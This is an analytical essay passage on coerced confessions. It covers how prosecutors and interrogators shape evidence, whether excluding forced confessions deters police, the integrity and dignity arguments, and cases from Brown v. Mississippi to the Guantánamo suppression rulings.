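The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to obtain convictions. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the average of her beliefs. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the method as sorting defendants into two bins. The prosecutor starts with only guilty people in the "convict" bin and adds innocent ones until the judge is indifferent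 between convicting and acquitting. He cannot put everyone in that bin because, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) notes, a rational judge would attach no meaning to a claim of guilt that he always made.

The judge gains nothing from this investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70 percent of the time. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 percent of defendants and correctly acquits 40 percent, so she is still right 70 percent of the time. Good's theorem still holds because the evidence has not made her decisions worse, but the prosecutor has designed the investigation so that it doesn't improve them.

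Police questioners are in a similar position but have fewer options. In the earlier example, where half the suspects were guilty, the ideal method for the police would draw confessions from every guilty suspect and a quarter of the innocent ones, so 62.5 percent of suspects would be convicted. Minimization comes closest to this ideal among the tactics in the table. Police who use heavy pressure are like a prosecutor who claims guilt too often.

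A stricter standard of proof reduces the prosecutor's advantage but does not remove it. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can gain even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate this aversion. If Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge demanded 91 percent certainty, the judge would convict 33 percent of defendants under the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, slightly more than the 30 percent who are guilty.

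The argument assumes that the prosecutor can commit to an investigation that the judge understands, a condition that *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) examines. Interrogators can often hide their tactics, and a court cannot discount a statement for pressure it does not know about. Secrecy therefore gives the police more reason to use pressure, including tactics that would be useless if the court knew of them.

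### Why the rule must come before the confession

A judge who wants to deter pressure faces a commitment problem. The judge would benefit from committing in advance to exclude confessions obtained under pressure, but excluding one will look wrong when the time comes. Suppose the police have used minimization and the suspect has confessed, so that the probability of guilt is 82 percent. If convicting an innocent person is four times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, the expected harm is 0.18 × 4, or 0.72, for convicting and 0.82 for acquitting, so the judge does better to convict. The same is true in every case of this kind, and police who know this will keep using minimization.

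Excluding the confession makes sense only as part of a policy that the police know about beforehand. A binding rule can carry out that policy because trial judges can't reconsider it whenever a confession looks convincing. Even judges who followed Bentham's instructions perfectly could not carry it out, because they would have to give this confession the weight it deserved. A machine that questioned the people it learned from would have similar difficulty ignoring useful answers.

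Rules fixed in advance can also change what suspects say. In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000), Seidmann and Stein argue that guilty suspects will lie if silence counts against them, which makes it harder to believe innocent suspects who tell similar stories. If silence doesn't count against them, some guilty suspects will stay silent instead, and the stories of suspects who speak become more credible.

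Interrogators also have commitment problems. *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) models an official who tortures a suspect for information that the official can check, such as the location of a bomb. The suspect may know nothing, and torture has drawbacks for the official as well. Each time the suspect stays silent, the official thinks it more likely that he knows nothing, and eventually no longer considers it worthwhile to continue. An informed suspect can therefore hope to end the torture by staying silent. If he talks, he proves that he has information and gives the official a reason to demand more.

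These problems limit how many rounds of torture the official can credibly threaten, however valuable the information is. The more often he can reconsider, the shorter each round becomes, so the same number of rounds is a weaker threat. As the rounds become very short, torture becomes worthless to him. A harsher method can make the problem worse, because a suspect who talks to avoid losing sleep may expect waterboarding next. Delegating to someone who enjoys torture doesn't help either, because that person won't stop when the suspect cooperates.

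If Baliga and Ely are right, a ban on torture loses less information than defenders of torture suppose. Their model is less reassuring for innocent suspects in criminal cases. A false address for a bomb is useless to an official who checks it, but a policeman who wants a conviction may find a false confession as useful as a true one.

### Whether exclusion changes what police do

The years before *Brown* show how little the threat of exclusion may achieve. Oliver lists fourteen confession cases with black defendants that the Mississippi Supreme Court decided between 1900 and 1934. The court reversed the conviction in eight of them. In a 1926 passage that the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted in *Brown*, it called coercing confessions and using them at trial "the curse of all countries". Eight years later, Dial whipped three suspects and did not deny it. Perhaps he did not expect poor defendants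 to win an appeal, or did not care whether they did.

The encyclopedia entry *Brown v. Mississippi* notes that the *Brown* decision did not end such methods either. In *Chambers v. Florida* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court extended protection to prisoners whom police had questioned repeatedly, in terrifying circumstances and without friends or lawyers. The later cases that the *Connelly* majority listed include 36 hours of questioning without sleep, a warning that a lynch mob might enter the jail, and, in a case decided in 1967, a gun held to a wounded man's head. These reported cases show that some police still used violence thirty years after *Brown*, but they cannot show how common such methods were.

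In 1986, the *Connelly* majority wrote that interrogators had turned to "more subtle forms of psychological persuasion". Exclusion gives police who want confessions they can use in court a reason to replace a forbidden method with one that judges will accept, so this change is what one would expect. But the timing alone does not prove that exclusion caused it. Newspapers, legislatures and a presidential commission had also attacked police torture, and the Mississippi and later Supreme Court cases offer no comparison of similar police forces with and without an exclusionary rule.

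Police training offers more direct evidence that interrogators pay attention to admissibility. Bull (2026), in *Interrogation and Disclosure of Evidence*, quotes the manual of the Reid Technique, the basis of most aggressive interrogation in North America. The manual says that courts have upheld the use of deceptive claims about evidence, but advises great caution because such tactics must not lead to involuntary or false confessions.

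The warnings that *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) required before police question a suspect in custody had a similar effect. Police must give the warnings if they want to use a confession, but officers in a survey that Bull cites estimated that 81 percent of suspects waive their rights. Oliver quotes Justice David Souter, who called a waiver a "virtual ticket of admissibility" because judges seldom find a confession involuntary after one. A rule that punishes police for omitting a warning gives them a strong reason to give it, but much less reason to question suspects gently afterwards. Officers in the same survey estimated that 23 percent of innocent suspects make some form of confession, which suggests that the threat of exclusion has not made interrogation safe.

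Exclusion also deters only the tactics that judges are willing to call coercive. Benner (1989), in *Requiem for Miranda*, complains that after *Connelly* coercion means whatever the individual judge finds offensive, which leaves police free to use deceptive tactics that exploit poor, uneducated or mentally disabled suspects. Offering sympathy and excuses does not look offensive, but in the earlier example it was the most rewarding tactic for the police and tripled the number of wrongful convictions.

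### The cost of freeing the guilty

Critics most often object that deterrence by exclusion rewards a guilty suspect for an officer's misconduct. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American evidence scholar of the early twentieth century, attacked the exclusion of unlawfully seized evidence as "misplaced sentimentality" and thought reliability alone should decide whether a court admits a confession. The *Connelly* majority likewise considered the loss of relevant evidence a substantial drawback.

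How large the cost is depends on how many police officers respond to the rule. In the earlier example, total harm is 45.5 if all the police use minimization and the court discounts correctly. Suppose that the court excludes such confessions instead, and that a share d of interrogators stop using minimization while the rest carry on. Harm is 39 where interrogators comply and 50 where they don't, because the court then acquits everyone. The average is:

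39d + 50(1 − d) = 50 − 11d

This is lower than 45.5 only if d is more than about 41 percent. If fewer interrogators respond, the court frees many guilty people and prevents too few false confessions to make up for it.

Defenders of exclusion can reply that if the rule deters all pressure, courts will have no pressured statements to exclude. A guilty suspect might still go free because he did not confess under lawful questioning, but that is an objection to the limits on police questioning, not to how courts enforce them. The reply is fair, but in the example those limits reduce the share of guilty suspects convicted from 81 to 46 percent.

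Better questioning methods could reduce that loss. The experiments Catlin and colleagues reviewed suggest that building rapport produces more true confessions than direct questioning. Bull reaches a related conclusion with a model in which suspects weigh a reduced sentence for confessing against the risk of a trial. Under confrontational questioning, police show the suspect the evidence, and an innocent person who sees strong evidence may confess to avoid a longer sentence. Under non-confrontational questioning, suspects know only that the police had enough evidence to question them. The prosecutor can then set a single reduced sentence that some guilty suspects accept and innocent ones refuse.

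In Bull's model, the non-confrontational method never does worse for society and sometimes does better, partly because it gets confessions from guilty people whose cases the prosecutor would otherwise have dropped. However, innocent suspects who refuse to confess can still be convicted at trial, and the model leaves out exhaustion and fear. The model supports withholding evidence from suspects more than it supports any particular rule about coercion.

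To deter forced confessions, courts must also exclude what the police find through them. An officer who can use the murder weapon has a good reason to beat a suspect until he says where it is, even if the court will never hear his words. The Mississippi Supreme Court accepted this in 1856, when it excluded evidence revealed by the forced confession of an enslaved man whose questioners had struck him and aimed a pistol at his face. Impey had done the same with the discoveries in Calcutta. Deterrence thus requires courts to give up evidence whose reliability nobody doubts, so they lose far more good evidence than they would by excluding only what is unreliable.

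### Other motives and other penalties

Exclusion can have little effect on police who do not need the confession in court. They may want to recover stolen goods, find an accomplice, frighten a neighbourhood or close a case. In an earlier version of Bull's model (Bull 2022), an officer who has decided to interrogate someone just wants a confession. Exclusion affects such an officer only if superiors or prosecutors care what happens to the confession later. Many suspects who confess also plead guilty, so no judge ever considers how the police questioned them. However, a defence lawyer who expects a court to exclude the confession can bargain for a better deal.

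Private citizens may be even harder to influence. The *Connelly* majority noted that even outrageous conduct by a private person does not make evidence inadmissible under the due process clause. The Georgia Supreme Court had taken a broader view in 1894, in a case where private citizens seized a suspect to find stolen money. It wrote that the law should not encourage "violent and lawless men" to commit one crime in order to detect another.

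Critics of exclusion prefer to punish the person who applied the pressure. A fine, dismissal or prison sentence can match the seriousness of the misconduct, whereas the effect of exclusion depends on how much the prosecution needs the confession. Officers can also be punished when their victims never stand trial, and punishing them doesn't free anyone who is guilty.

Getting anyone to impose it is difficult. Oliver quotes a Kansas judge who observed in 1924 that earlier courts had told victims of illegal searches to sue the officers, and that people now generally recognised exclusion as the only effective remedy. A 1923 comment in the *Yale Law Journal* called the inadequacy of such lawsuits well known. Suing is even harder for someone the police have beaten in secret. Charles McCormick, a scholar who disagreed with Wigmore, argued that modern police torture had become more common than the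 rack ever was because officers acted in secret and without oversight, whereas using the rack had required a judge's permission.

Exclusion is practical because a defendant facing prison has a strong reason to expose what the police did, and the judge can act without waiting for a prosecutor to charge the officer. But the defendant must prove the pressure, and proof is not always enough. Dial, a deputy, admitted the whippings in *Brown* and was still serving in the courtroom during the trial.

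## Excluding because using the statement is itself wrong

Suppose a policeman acting alone beats a true confession out of a murderer and then dies. The jury will give the confession exactly the weight it deserves, and no other officer will ever learn how the court treated it. Neither reliability nor deterrence gives the court a reason to exclude the confession. Anyone who still thinks the court should refuse it must believe that using it is wrong in itself.

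### A confession that was probably true

The leading American case for this view is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rogers v. Richmond* (1961). In January 1954, police in New Haven, Connecticut, questioned Rogers about a fatal shooting during a liquor store robbery. They had arrested him for a different robbery, and ballistic tests linked the revolver he was carrying to the shooting. The officers let him smoke, gave him a sandwich and coffee, and never used or threatened violence. After six hours without a confession, an assistant police chief pretended to phone colleagues and tell them to be ready to bring in Rogers's wife. About an hour later he indicated he was going to have her arrested, and Rogers confessed. Rogers later testified that she had arthritis and that he had wanted to spare her.

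The trial judge admitted the confession because he thought the trick would not tend to produce a false one. That is doubtful, since an innocent man might also confess to protect a sick wife. But Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court majority, held that the judge should not have considered whether the confession was likely to be true, only whether the police had overborne Rogers's will to resist. He noted that the Court had overturned convictions in many earlier cases even though other evidence left little doubt that the confession was true.

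The Court did not decide whether Rogers's confession was voluntary, but gave Connecticut the chance to try him again under the correct test. Levy, in *Rogers v. Richmond*, calls the case the first in which the Court rejected trustworthiness as part of the constitutional standard. Three years later, in *Jackson v. Denno*, the Court added that a conviction based even partly on a coerced confession is unconstitutional, even if the other evidence was enough to convict.

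### The will, self-incrimination and the court's integrity

Frankfurter's opinion draws on several ideas about why using such a confession is wrong. One is respect for the speaker's will. People have a right to decide whether to answer their accusers, and a court that relies on a forced confession ignores that right.

A man who confesses to stop a beating does make a decision, which is a problem for this argument. He compares confessing with more pain and chooses to confess, perhaps rationally. He is wronged because nobody had the right to make him choose between the two. Judges who ask whether the police "overbore" a suspect's will therefore also have to decide which choices the police may impose, and the word gives them little help. In *Culombe v. Connecticut*, also from 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an illiterate man with a mental disability. The police had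 questioned him intermittently for days, but he confessed after an upsetting visit from his wife and sick daughter. His wife had urged him to tell the truth during the visit, so it is hard to say whose pressure overcame his will.

Another idea is that the state must not make someone the instrument of their own conviction. Frankfurter contrasted an accusatorial system, in which the state must find its own evidence, with an inquisitorial one that extracts the case from the accused. Schulhofer (1996), in *Confessions and the Court*, quotes his remark in *Culombe* that people "are not to be exploited for the information necessary to condemn them". Someone can accept that a murderer deserves punishment and still object to forcing him to help bring it about, which answers Bentham's claim that being made to incriminate oneself is a hardship only because punishment follows.

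The argument also explains why many legal systems let police force a suspect to give fingerprints but not a confession. His fingerprints exist whatever he decides, while a confession requires his cooperation. This distinction is less convincing when officers hold a suspect down to take his blood, since he may feel at least as used as one they pester with questions.

The integrity argument concerns the court rather than the speaker. A court that relies on statements obtained by torture takes part in the abuse, whoever committed it. In *Lyons v. Oklahoma* (1944), the Supreme Court said that such statements are "not premises from which a civilized forum will infer guilt". But it upheld Lyons's conviction because he had confessed again about twelve hours after the police abused him, and the jury could find that the second confession was voluntary.

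These arguments lead to different results when police torture a witness and use what he says to convict someone else. The defendant has neither incriminated himself nor been coerced. The witness has grounds for complaint, but he is not on trial. Only the integrity argument clearly explains why the court should refuse the evidence.

### Torture evidence from other countries

Article 15 of the United Nations Convention against Torture (1984) requires states to ensure that nobody can use a statement as evidence in any proceedings once it has been established that torture produced it. The only exception is a case against an accused torturer, where the statement may be used to prove that the victim made it. The article does not mention objects that the police find through such statements.

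In *A v Home Secretary (No 2)* (2005), the House of Lords held that a special tribunal could not hear evidence that foreign officials might have obtained by torture without British involvement. According to the International Crimes Database's *A v. Secretary of State for the Home Department (No. 2)*, the case concerned ten men whom the government had certified as suspected international terrorists. The men could appeal to the tribunal.

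Deterrence explains this result poorly, because a British tribunal has little influence over foreign interrogators. Lord Bingham relied on the integrity argument as well as on unreliability and unfairness. He considered torture evidence incompatible with the principles of a tribunal that administers justice.

The judges disagreed about how likely torture had to be before a statement was excluded. Lord Bingham and two others would have excluded a statement if there was a real risk that it came from torture. The majority of four required the tribunal to find that torture was more likely than not. A detainee who does not know which country supplied the evidence, let alone which prisoner, can rarely show this, so the majority's test made a ban that was absolute in principle much weaker in practice.

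The decision also left in place the English rule from *Warickshall*, which lets a court use what the police find through an excluded confession. *Evidence from 3rd Party Torture Inadmissible*, a summary of the Lords' decision, quotes a Zimbabwean judge who rejected this rule. He thought a court could not condemn torture while using "the mute confession resulting from torture". He argued that using it encourages more torture, but the rule is also a problem for a court concerned with its own integrity. If a court becomes complicit by relying on what a man said under torture, it seems to become complicit too by relying on a corpse he was tortured into revealing.

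### The pond near Frankfurt

The European Court of Human Rights faced that difficulty in *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010). In 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, killed an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt and collected a ransom from the boy's family. When the police arrested him, they believed the boy might still be alive. On the deputy police chief's orders, an officer threatened Gäfgen with severe pain, and within about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body. Officers took him there, to a pond outside the city, and found the body and the tracks of his car.

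The German trial court excluded what Gäfgen had told the police but admitted the physical evidence. He then confessed in court, saying he did so out of remorse, and the court sentenced him to life in prison.

The European Court held that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not torture, and that Germany had punished the officers too lightly. It nevertheless found, by eleven votes to six, that the trial was fair. The judgment distinguished four situations:

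| How the police treated the suspect | Effect of using his statement | Effect of using objects found through it |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | Trial always unfair | Trial always unfair |
| Inhuman treatment short of torture | Trial always unfair | Trial unfair only if the objects affected the verdict or sentence |

The majority thought the body and the tyre tracks had not affected the verdict, because the trial court based the conviction on Gäfgen's new confession and used the physical evidence only to check it. The dissenting judges doubted that the confession was independent of that evidence. A defendant who knows that the court will hear about the body has little to gain by denying the crime, so the threat may have contributed to the later confession too. Gäfgen expressed his remorse after the trial court had refused to exclude the physical evidence, though the remorse may have been genuine.

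The same court later extended the rule to torture by private criminals. In *Ćwik v Poland* (2020), members of a gang had tortured a man and recorded what he said, and the police found the recording. Polish courts used it to convict another man, and the European Court held that this made his trial unfair. In the United States, the *Connelly* majority, which was concerned with deterring the police, had taken the opposite view of abuse by private citizens. If the purpose of exclusion is to protect the court's integrity, it matters less who the torturer was.

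### Statements made after CIA detention

The military commissions at Guantánamo Bay, which the United States created to try suspected terrorists, have had to decide how long the effects of torture last. The CIA held the defendants in secret prisons for years before transferring them to Guantánamo in September 2006. A few months later, FBI agents questioned them again, without violence, to collect evidence for trial.

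The commissions' rules bar any statement obtained by torture or by cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, along with evidence derived from it. Other statements must generally be reliable and voluntary. The prosecution has to prove that a statement meets these conditions.

Ammar al-Baluchi is accused of sending money to the September 11, 2001 hijackers. Judge Matthew McCall suppressed his statements to the FBI in April 2025 (Military Commissions Trial Judiciary, *Mr. al Baluchi's Motion to Suppress Alleged Statements as Involuntary*, 2025). The CIA had questioned al-Baluchi more than 1,000 times in three and a half years. The physical abuse ended after three and a half days, but he remained isolated and under threat of worse treatment if he stopped cooperating. McCall found that the CIA had trained al-Baluchi to answer any American official.

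The FBI agents told al-Baluchi that he did not have to talk. The prosecution's lawyer also pointed to prayer breaks, shared lunches and friendly conversation, according to Lawdragon's *Fate of 9/11 torture ruling in hands of military appeals judges* (2026). McCall accepted that the agents had behaved professionally, but not that al-Baluchi believed he could refuse. The agents had not told him that he could consult a lawyer or that the prosecution would not use his statements to the CIA. McCall compared the interviews with a hearing two months later, at which al-Baluchi had a representative and a board president who explained his rights. There he denied any knowing part in the attacks, which McCall thought was how an accused man with free will would behave.

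McCall gave three grounds for suppression: the statements were involuntary, the prosecution had not shown that they were free of the effects of torture and other abuse, and it had not shown that they were independent of what al-Baluchi had told the CIA. The defence had also argued that the statements were unreliable, but McCall did not give this as a ground. At least part of the prosecution's case is probably true, since al-Baluchi admitted at the later hearing that he had sent money to one of the hijackers.

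The prosecution appealed. Its lawyer argued in February 2026 that the FBI had obtained the statements by building rapport, not by torture. The defence replied that al-Baluchi had made them only because the CIA had conditioned him first. The appeal was still pending on October 8, 2026, as Lawdragon's *Sept. 11 Judge Suppresses Final FBI Confession* (2026) reports.

By then a new judge, Michael Schrama, had suppressed the FBI statements of the other three defendants, Mustafa al-Hawsawi, Walid bin Attash and Khalid Shaikh Mohammad, the alleged planner of the attacks. He held that Mohammad's FBI interviews, in a building that the CIA had once used as a secret prison, were no "genuine break from his past treatment", as quoted in Lawdragon's *Judge Cites Extraordinary Abuse in Suppressing Alleged 9/11 Mastermind's Confession* (2026). Schrama based these rulings on voluntariness and did not decide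 whether the CIA's treatment was torture. The Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *Mr. Mohammad's Motion to Suppress Letterhead Memorandum Statements* (2026) records that Mohammad's defence had asked him to rule on voluntariness alone and had reserved the argument about torture. The prosecution chose not to appeal the rulings on Mohammad and al-Hawsawi, partly to keep a trial date in June 2028. It had not yet decided whether to appeal the ruling on bin Attash.

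Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri's case is further along. He is accused of planning the 2000 bombing of the USS Cole, which killed 17 American sailors. In January 2025 a military appeals court upheld the suppression of his FBI statements, agreeing with the trial judge that four months at Guantánamo could not undo years of coercion. Jury selection began in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Trial of accused USS Cole attack mastermind opens at Guantanamo* (2026). This is the first death penalty case the commissions have brought to trial, and the jury will decide it without his FBI statements.

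Deterrence explains little about these rulings, since the FBI agents did not abuse anyone and the CIA wanted intelligence more than convictions. The judges relied mainly on the argument from the will. They asked whether each man was free to refuse when he spoke to the FBI, however politely the agents questioned him.

### Whether using a statement adds a wrong

Critics can object that the wrong happened during the interrogation and was over before the trial. They can add that the court did not hurt anyone and that ignoring the confession does not undo the pain. Schulhofer similarly complains that exclusion does not redress the suspect's injuries.

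One argument compares using a coerced statement to buying stolen goods. Someone who knowingly buys a stolen watch wrongs its owner, even though the theft is over, because the owner still has a right to the watch. Similarly, if a suspect had a right to keep his knowledge to himself, a court that uses it against him violates that right again. The comparison is imperfect because the police cannot forget a confession the way a buyer can return a watch. But the argument requires only that a court can decline to use the confession, which it can.

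Benefiting from a wrong is not always wrong. A surgeon who transplants a murder victim's heart does not join in the murder, and the murderer did not kill to supply the heart. But police who beat a suspect for a confession usually want a conviction, and a court that convicts him on that confession completes their plan. The police and the court also belong to the same state, so the court cannot easily treat the beating as someone else's act.

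This reasoning is strongest for a case like *Brown v. Mississippi*, where the deputies wanted confessions for a trial. It is weaker when a foreign government tortured the speaker, and weaker still when the torturers wanted to prevent attacks and gave no thought to a trial. In such cases, the objection has to rest on the court's claim to condemn people in the name of the law. Its condemnation loses authority if it depends on a serious crime against the person it condemns. Even so, a judgment can be correct when the judge has no standing to make it, and the family of a murdered child may care more about whether it is correct than about the judge's standing.

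### Helping the speaker and saving lives

A tortured person may want a court to hear what they said. Suppose interrogators torture a man for days to make him name his accomplices, and he insists throughout that he has none. At his trial he wants to show that he never changed his story. The argument from the will gives no reason to stop him, since he now chooses to use his own words, and he would not be incriminating himself. It would be strange for a court to protect its reputation by convicting a torture victim who might be innocent, even if concern for its integrity might make it hesitate to rely on anything that torture produced.

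Read literally, Article 15 bars the statement anyway, because it applies to "any proceedings" and makes an exception only for cases against torturers. A better rule would let a victim waive the protection. The decision is harder when another defendant wants to use the statement, for instance because the tortured man confessed to the crime the defendant is on trial for. The tortured man has not agreed to this use, but excluding his statement might send an innocent person to prison. The court could hear it, bar its use against the man who made it, and give it much less weight because he was tortured.

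Outside court, the claims of people in danger can outweigh the objection to using a tortured person's words. If a foreign agency reports that a prisoner has revealed a bomb at a railway station, the police should evacuate the station even if they suspect he was tortured. Lord Nicholls accepted in the 2005 case that a government cannot be expected to ignore such information when lives are at risk. The police are not using the prisoner's words to condemn him, and the people at the station have done nothing to lose their claim to protection. Regularly accepting such information may encourage torture, which is a reason to object to the practice even if ignoring a particular warning would be wrong.

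A minister may therefore arrest a suspect because of information that the tribunal must later refuse to hear. The difference is defensible because an arrest can prevent an immediate danger, while the tribunal decides whether the state may keep holding the suspect. But the government must then find other evidence or release someone it may have good reason to fear.

### Why tricks and promises are different

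Violence is a clear wrong under all three arguments, but a promise is not. When the postmaster in Calcutta offered to forgive Chattoor, he gave him another option. Chattoor could still say nothing and be no worse off than before the offer. A threat of violence makes silence worse for a suspect than he has any right to expect. Chief Justice Impey saw the wrong in breaking the promise afterwards, so a court would not have this objection if the postmaster had kept his word.

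Deception is harder to classify. If the police lie to a suspect about fingerprints, he can still refuse to speak, so they have not overborne his will in the ordinary sense. But they have given him false reasons for his choice, and he would object if he knew. The philosopher Immanuel Kant condemned lying promises because the person deceived cannot agree to how the liar is using him. On Kant's view, police who lie to a suspect use him as a means to his own conviction about as surely as police who threaten him.

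Most courts have not gone that far, and there are reasons to hesitate. Undercover officers routinely deceive criminals, and few people think a court wrongs a drug dealer by hearing what he told an undercover officer. The integrity argument also allows for degrees, since relying on a lie is less shameful than relying on a whipping. *Rogers* involved a bluff, but the pressure came from the threat to arrest a sick woman.

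But if the dignity ground covers only severe pressure, it may give the least protection to the people who need it most. Schulhofer reports the criticism that the voluntariness test allowed considerable pressure, which worked best on suspects who were ignorant of their rights or easily dominated. A frightened teenager may not see through a false offer of sympathy as an experienced criminal can, and may never think of refusing to talk. Judges can partly correct for this by considering the suspect's age and mental condition, but they must then decide how much manipulation is too much for each person.

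### The utilitarian reply

A utilitarian, who judges acts and rules by their consequences, can accept that forced confessions are bad and still deny that using one is always wrong. The suspect's distress at hearing the confession in court counts against using it, as does any loss of public trust in the courts. On this view, the court should weigh these harms against the harm of freeing a criminal, and calling the evidence shameful only expresses a feeling unless it identifies some further harm.

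In the earlier example of a confession obtained through minimization, the expected harm was 0.72 for convicting and 0.82 for acquitting, on a scale where a wrongful acquittal counts as 1. Now let w be the harm of using the confession, apart from its effect on the accuracy of the verdict. The court should convict only if:

0.72 + w < 0.82

So a w above 0.1, a tenth of the harm of a wrongful acquittal, is enough to exclude this confession. If the police have found the body and guilt is certain, acquitting has an expected harm of 1 and convicting has none, so w must be above 1 to exclude it. If the crime is so serious that a wrongful acquittal is a hundred times as harmful, w must be above 100. Whatever fixed value w has, the confession would be admitted if the crime were serious enough.

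People who defend exclusion on grounds of dignity reject the calculation because they see a suspect's right as a limit on what the court may do in pursuit of accurate verdicts, not as one more harm to add up. On their view, a terrorist's victims can demand that the state use every permitted method to convict him, but not that it use torture evidence. In the September 11 case, the prosecution still plans to rely on recordings, intercepted calls and documents, if the judge admits them. But when a confession is the only evidence, respecting the right may mean letting a murderer go free.

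The law often combines the two approaches. In *Balancing Truth Against Human Rights*, Thaman (2013) calls absolute bans, such as those on torture evidence, "pre-balancing" because lawmakers have already weighed truth against rights and left the trial judge no choice. For less serious violations, many countries let the judge weigh the wrong against the gravity of the charge. Thaman thinks courts that do this give up fundamental rights too readily. Based on the numbers above, one reason may be that when judges weigh a fixed wrong against the seriousness of the crime, the right fails in the cases where police are most tempted to violate it.

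A utilitarian can also support an absolute ban by arguing that judges facing a terrible crime will underestimate the harm of using evidence obtained by torture. The two sides then agree on most real cases, but not on the confession that the dead policeman obtained. If judges could make an exception for that case without weakening the ban elsewhere, a utilitarian would want them to convict. Many people would still object. The utilitarian can explain this reluctance as a habit formed in ordinary cases, where using forced confessions does encourage more force. Defenders of dignity can reply that this explanation does not show the reluctance is mistaken, since people learn sound moral judgments from ordinary cases too.

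## How courts draw the line, and the options between admitting and excluding

Whatever a court's reason for excluding forced confessions, a judge has to decide which confessions were forced. Suspects and police officers often disagree about what happened, and most pressure is much milder than a whipping. The outcome depends on who makes the decision, how sure they must be and which facts they may consider.

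### Why the trial jury may not decide alone

On June 14, 1960, Nathan Jackson robbed a Brooklyn hotel and then fatally shot a policeman, who shot him twice. Jackson admitted the shooting to a detective at the hospital. Two hours later, he told a prosecutor that he had fired first. By then he had lost half a litre of blood, and hospital staff had just given him a strong painkiller. The jury heard both statements, and the court sentenced him to death.

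In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected New York's procedure for deciding whether a confession was voluntary. The trial judge could exclude a confession only if nobody could reasonably find it voluntary. Otherwise the jury heard it with the rest of the evidence, and had to ignore it if they decided it was involuntary. The Court reasoned that jurors who believed a confession would feel a "natural and potent pressure" to call it voluntary, because otherwise a guilty man might go free. Jurors who did find it involuntary might still be unable to ignore it. Since a jury announces only its verdict, nobody could tell whether either had happened.

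The Court accepted two other procedures. Under the orthodox rule, the judge alone decides whether a confession was voluntary, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Under the Massachusetts rule, the jury may also reconsider voluntariness, but only after the judge has found the confession voluntary. In both procedures, the judge excludes confessions found involuntary, and the jury can give less weight to the rest.

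### How sure the judge must be

Don Lego's case turned on one man's word against that of five policemen.

An Illinois jury convicted Lego of armed robbery in 1961, partly because of a confession that he said the police had beaten out of him with a gun butt. He claimed that the local police chief, a neighbour and former classmate of the robbery victim, wanted revenge. A photograph from the next day showed Lego's face swollen and bloody. The chief and four officers denied beating him, and the judge believed them because Lego admitted that he had scuffled with the victim.

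In *Lego v. Twomey* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by four votes to three, holding that the prosecution need only show that a confession was more likely than not voluntary (a "preponderance of the evidence"). States could set a higher standard, and the Court listed six, including New York, that required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, argued that the lower standard makes sense only if admitting an involuntary confession is no worse than excluding a voluntary one. His point can be put exactly. If admitting an involuntary confession is k times as bad as excluding a voluntary one, a judge should admit a confession only when:

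probability that it was voluntary > k / (k + 1)

When k is 1, the threshold is 50 percent, and when k is 10, it is about 91 percent. Suppose judges hear 100 disputed confessions, each 70 percent likely to have been voluntary. They would admit all 100 at the 50 percent threshold, including about 30 involuntary ones, and exclude all 100 at the 91 percent threshold, including about 70 voluntary ones.

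The majority replied that nobody had shown that the lower standard led to bad rulings. This reply is weak because a judge who wrongly believes the police usually leaves no record of the mistake. The majority argued more convincingly that a higher standard would keep truthful evidence from juries and would probably do little more to deter the police.

### Two tests for too much pressure

American judges ask whether a confession was "the product of an essentially free and unconstrained choice". They consider the totality of the circumstances, including what the questioners did and what the suspect was like. *Promoting Accuracy in the Use of Confession Evidence* (Leo, Neufeld and colleagues, 2013) quotes one scholar's complaint that under this test "virtually everything is relevant and nothing is determinative".

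The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) shows how far judges can disagree about the same circumstances. Oreste Fulminante was in a federal prison when a rumour spread that he had murdered a child. His friend Anthony Sarivola, a prisoner whom the FBI was secretly paying for information, said he knew other inmates were treating Fulminante roughly and offered to protect him if he told the truth. Fulminante then said he had killed his eleven-year-old stepdaughter.

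The trial judge found this confession voluntary, but the Arizona Supreme Court found it coerced. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed, five to four, that it was coerced, holding that a credible threat of violence was enough even though the threat came from other prisoners. The majority noted that Fulminante had left school in the fourth grade and had coped badly with an earlier prison term. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, thought a man with so much prison experience could presumably look after himself. He also noted that Fulminante had formally agreed that he never told Sarivola he was afraid or asked for protection.

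In England, section 76 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* sets out two grounds for excluding a confession. A judge must exclude it if it may have resulted from oppression, which includes torture, degrading treatment and threats of violence, or from anything said or done that was likely "to render unreliable any confession which might be made" by the defendant. The defence or the judge can raise either ground, and the prosecution then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

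The second ground does not require misconduct, so a kindly promise like the postmaster's to Chattoor could be enough. Because the section refers to "any confession" the suspect might have made, the judge considers how the promise would tend to affect a person in that position, not whether this confession is true. In terms of likelihood ratios, the judge looks at how the pressure changes confession rates and leaves out the other evidence of guilt. HSE's *Admissibility of confessions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, also lists a separate power, under section 78, to exclude evidence because using it would be unfair.

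### The cost of a sharp line

Pressure comes in degrees, but a judge must either admit a confession or exclude it. In the same simple model as before, pressure overrides some suspects, and the rest confess at the same invented rates. Suppose judges exclude a confession if the pressure would override more than 10 percent of suspects, and the other evidence makes guilt 50 percent likely.

| Suspects overridden | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability of guilt | What the jury believes if it discounts correctly |
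|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5.9 | 85% | 85% |
| 11% | 5.0 | 83% | 50%, because it never hears the confession |

The two confessions are almost equally good evidence, yet the jury's beliefs differ by 35 points. The gap is wider if jurors take the judge's ruling to mean there was no pressure, because they would then use the unpressured ratio of 30 for the first confession and put the probability of guilt at 97 percent.

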